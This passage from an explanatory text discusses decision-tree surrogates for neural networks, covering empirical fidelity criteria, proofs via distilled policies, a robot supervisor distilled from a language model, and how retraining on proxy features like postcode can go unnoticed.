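A surrogate can also be useful to people who make no claim about the network's reasoning. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) applies to surrogates an idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that scientists can accept a theory because it fits everything they have observed, without believing its claims about things they can't observe. The surrogate must give the network's answer on every recorded input, and whoever maintains it must revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. It isn't guaranteed to match the network on other inputs.

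The postcode tree would fail this rule. If the only features are income, race and postcode, no tree that ignores race can match the network on all 1,000 applicants. Whoever maintains the tree would have to add race to remove the 20 disagreements, which appear in an average only as a 2% loss. If race and postcode always coincided, a tree could satisfy the rule without using race. A list of all the recorded cases with the network's answers would also satisfy the rule, so Müller and colleagues use further criteria, such as compactness, to choose among surrogates that fit.

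Engineers also extract trees to prove things about them. Bastani and colleagues introduced an early example, VIPER, in 2018 for agents trained by trial and error. Bewley reports that they trained the tree on situations that the tree itself got into, which improved its performance, and then analysed it to prove stability and robustness properties of the original agent. He questions using the tree to prove properties of the agent. An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so a tree and a network that differ slightly can end up in quite different situations. High fidelity in the situations the tree meets may be weak evidence of fidelity in those the network meets.

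If the tree is the model that runs, a proof about the tree covers the whole decision. Applying the proof to the network requires showing that the tree and the network agree in every situation where a difference could break the guarantee. Agreement in 99% of cases isn't enough, because a crash could happen in the remaining 1%.

### A robot supervisor distilled from a language model

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, use distillation to replace a neural network with a decision tree. Their simulated warehouse robot follows a planned route, but it can get stuck when something unexpected blocks the way. Every two seconds, a supervisor receives a report on the robot's state and chooses what to do, for example plan a new route, wait, call a human or continue. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, can make this choice, but it typically takes 1.5 seconds to answer, while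 a tree takes about six millionths of a second.

The tree starts empty and grows while the robot works:

1. If a trusted rule in the tree covers the report, the tree decides. Otherwise the language model does, and its answer becomes a new rule.
2. A rule becomes trusted once the language model has confirmed it in two separate episodes. If a later answer contradicts the rule, the tree splits it at the first feature on which the two reports differ. After repeated contradictions, such cases always go back to the language model.
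3. After each episode, the researchers' program replays it with "continue" in place of each intervention, to see whether the intervention was needed. It retires a rule after ten of its interventions have turned out to be unnecessary or harmful and almost none needed.

After 200 training layouts, Ceder and colleagues froze the tree and tested it without the language model on 20 new layouts. Success meant reaching the goal, or calling a human if there was no way through.

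| Supervisor | Layouts handled correctly, of 20 | Language-model calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 0 |
| Language model alone | 16.3 (average of three runs) | 24.6 |
| Frozen tree | 18.3 (average of three runs) | 0 |

The tree did slightly better than its teacher, but the difference was only two layouts out of 20 over three runs. Speed may explain some of it, since the language model's decisions took effect about a second and a half after the report. On 100 further layouts, the three trees handled 96, 92 and 96 correctly, and the hand-written rules handled 95.

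Replaying the episodes mattered most during training, when the full method handled 198 of the 200 layouts correctly on average, compared with 192 for distillation alone. The language model tended to make the robot wait for any pedestrian on its route. This looked successful because the pedestrian usually walked on and the robot started moving again. The replays showed that most of these waits were unnecessary or only delayed the robot, and the program retired the rule in the sixth episode of every run. But in a separate experiment with repeated layouts, the language model sometimes taught the retired rule again.

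By the last 25 training layouts, the robot consulted the language model only about once in ten episodes. But the tree doesn't refer every unfamiliar case to the model, because new rules test only a few features. A rule learned from a walking pedestrian can also match a person or vehicle that will never move. When the tree runs without the language model and no rule applies, the robot continues.

Ceder and colleagues judge the tree by how episodes end, which is the right measure for a tree meant to replace the language model. They also deliberately make the tree less like the model by retiring bad rules. The tree's conditions are readable because the researchers chose the 13 features and took most of the thresholds from the instructions they gave the model. The tree therefore gives little evidence about how the model weighs a report. All the tests were in simulation, and replaying an episode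 accurately will be harder with a real robot.

### What a user can find out

What users can learn from a tree depends on whether it replaces the network, serves as an idealised model of it, or is kept as a record of its answers.

| Question | Tree replaces the network | Tree is a tested idealisation | Tree is a maintained record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the system do on a familiar case? | Exactly what the tree gives | Probably what the tree gives, at the measured fidelity | Exactly what the tree gives for recorded cases, probably for similar ones |
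| What will it do on an unfamiliar case? | What the tree gives, though this may be a bad decision | Unknown outside the tested range | Unknown until someone records the network's answer |
| What will it do after retraining? | Whatever the new tree gives | Unknown until someone repeats the tests | Unknown until someone checks the record against the new network |
| Why did it give this answer? | Because of the tests on the path | Because of certain inputs, by unknown steps | No answer |

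Retraining can go unnoticed because the tree may still match the network. Müller and colleagues assume that the network stays fixed while they collect observations. If the bank removed race from its data and trained a new network on the old decisions, the new network would probably learn to use postcode instead, since postcode predicts those decisions almost as well. The postcode tree's fidelity would rise from 98% to 100%, and the inputs on its paths, which were wrong for the old network, would be right for the new one. Anyone who looked only at fidelity would see a slight improvement, but not that the reason for the refusals had changed.
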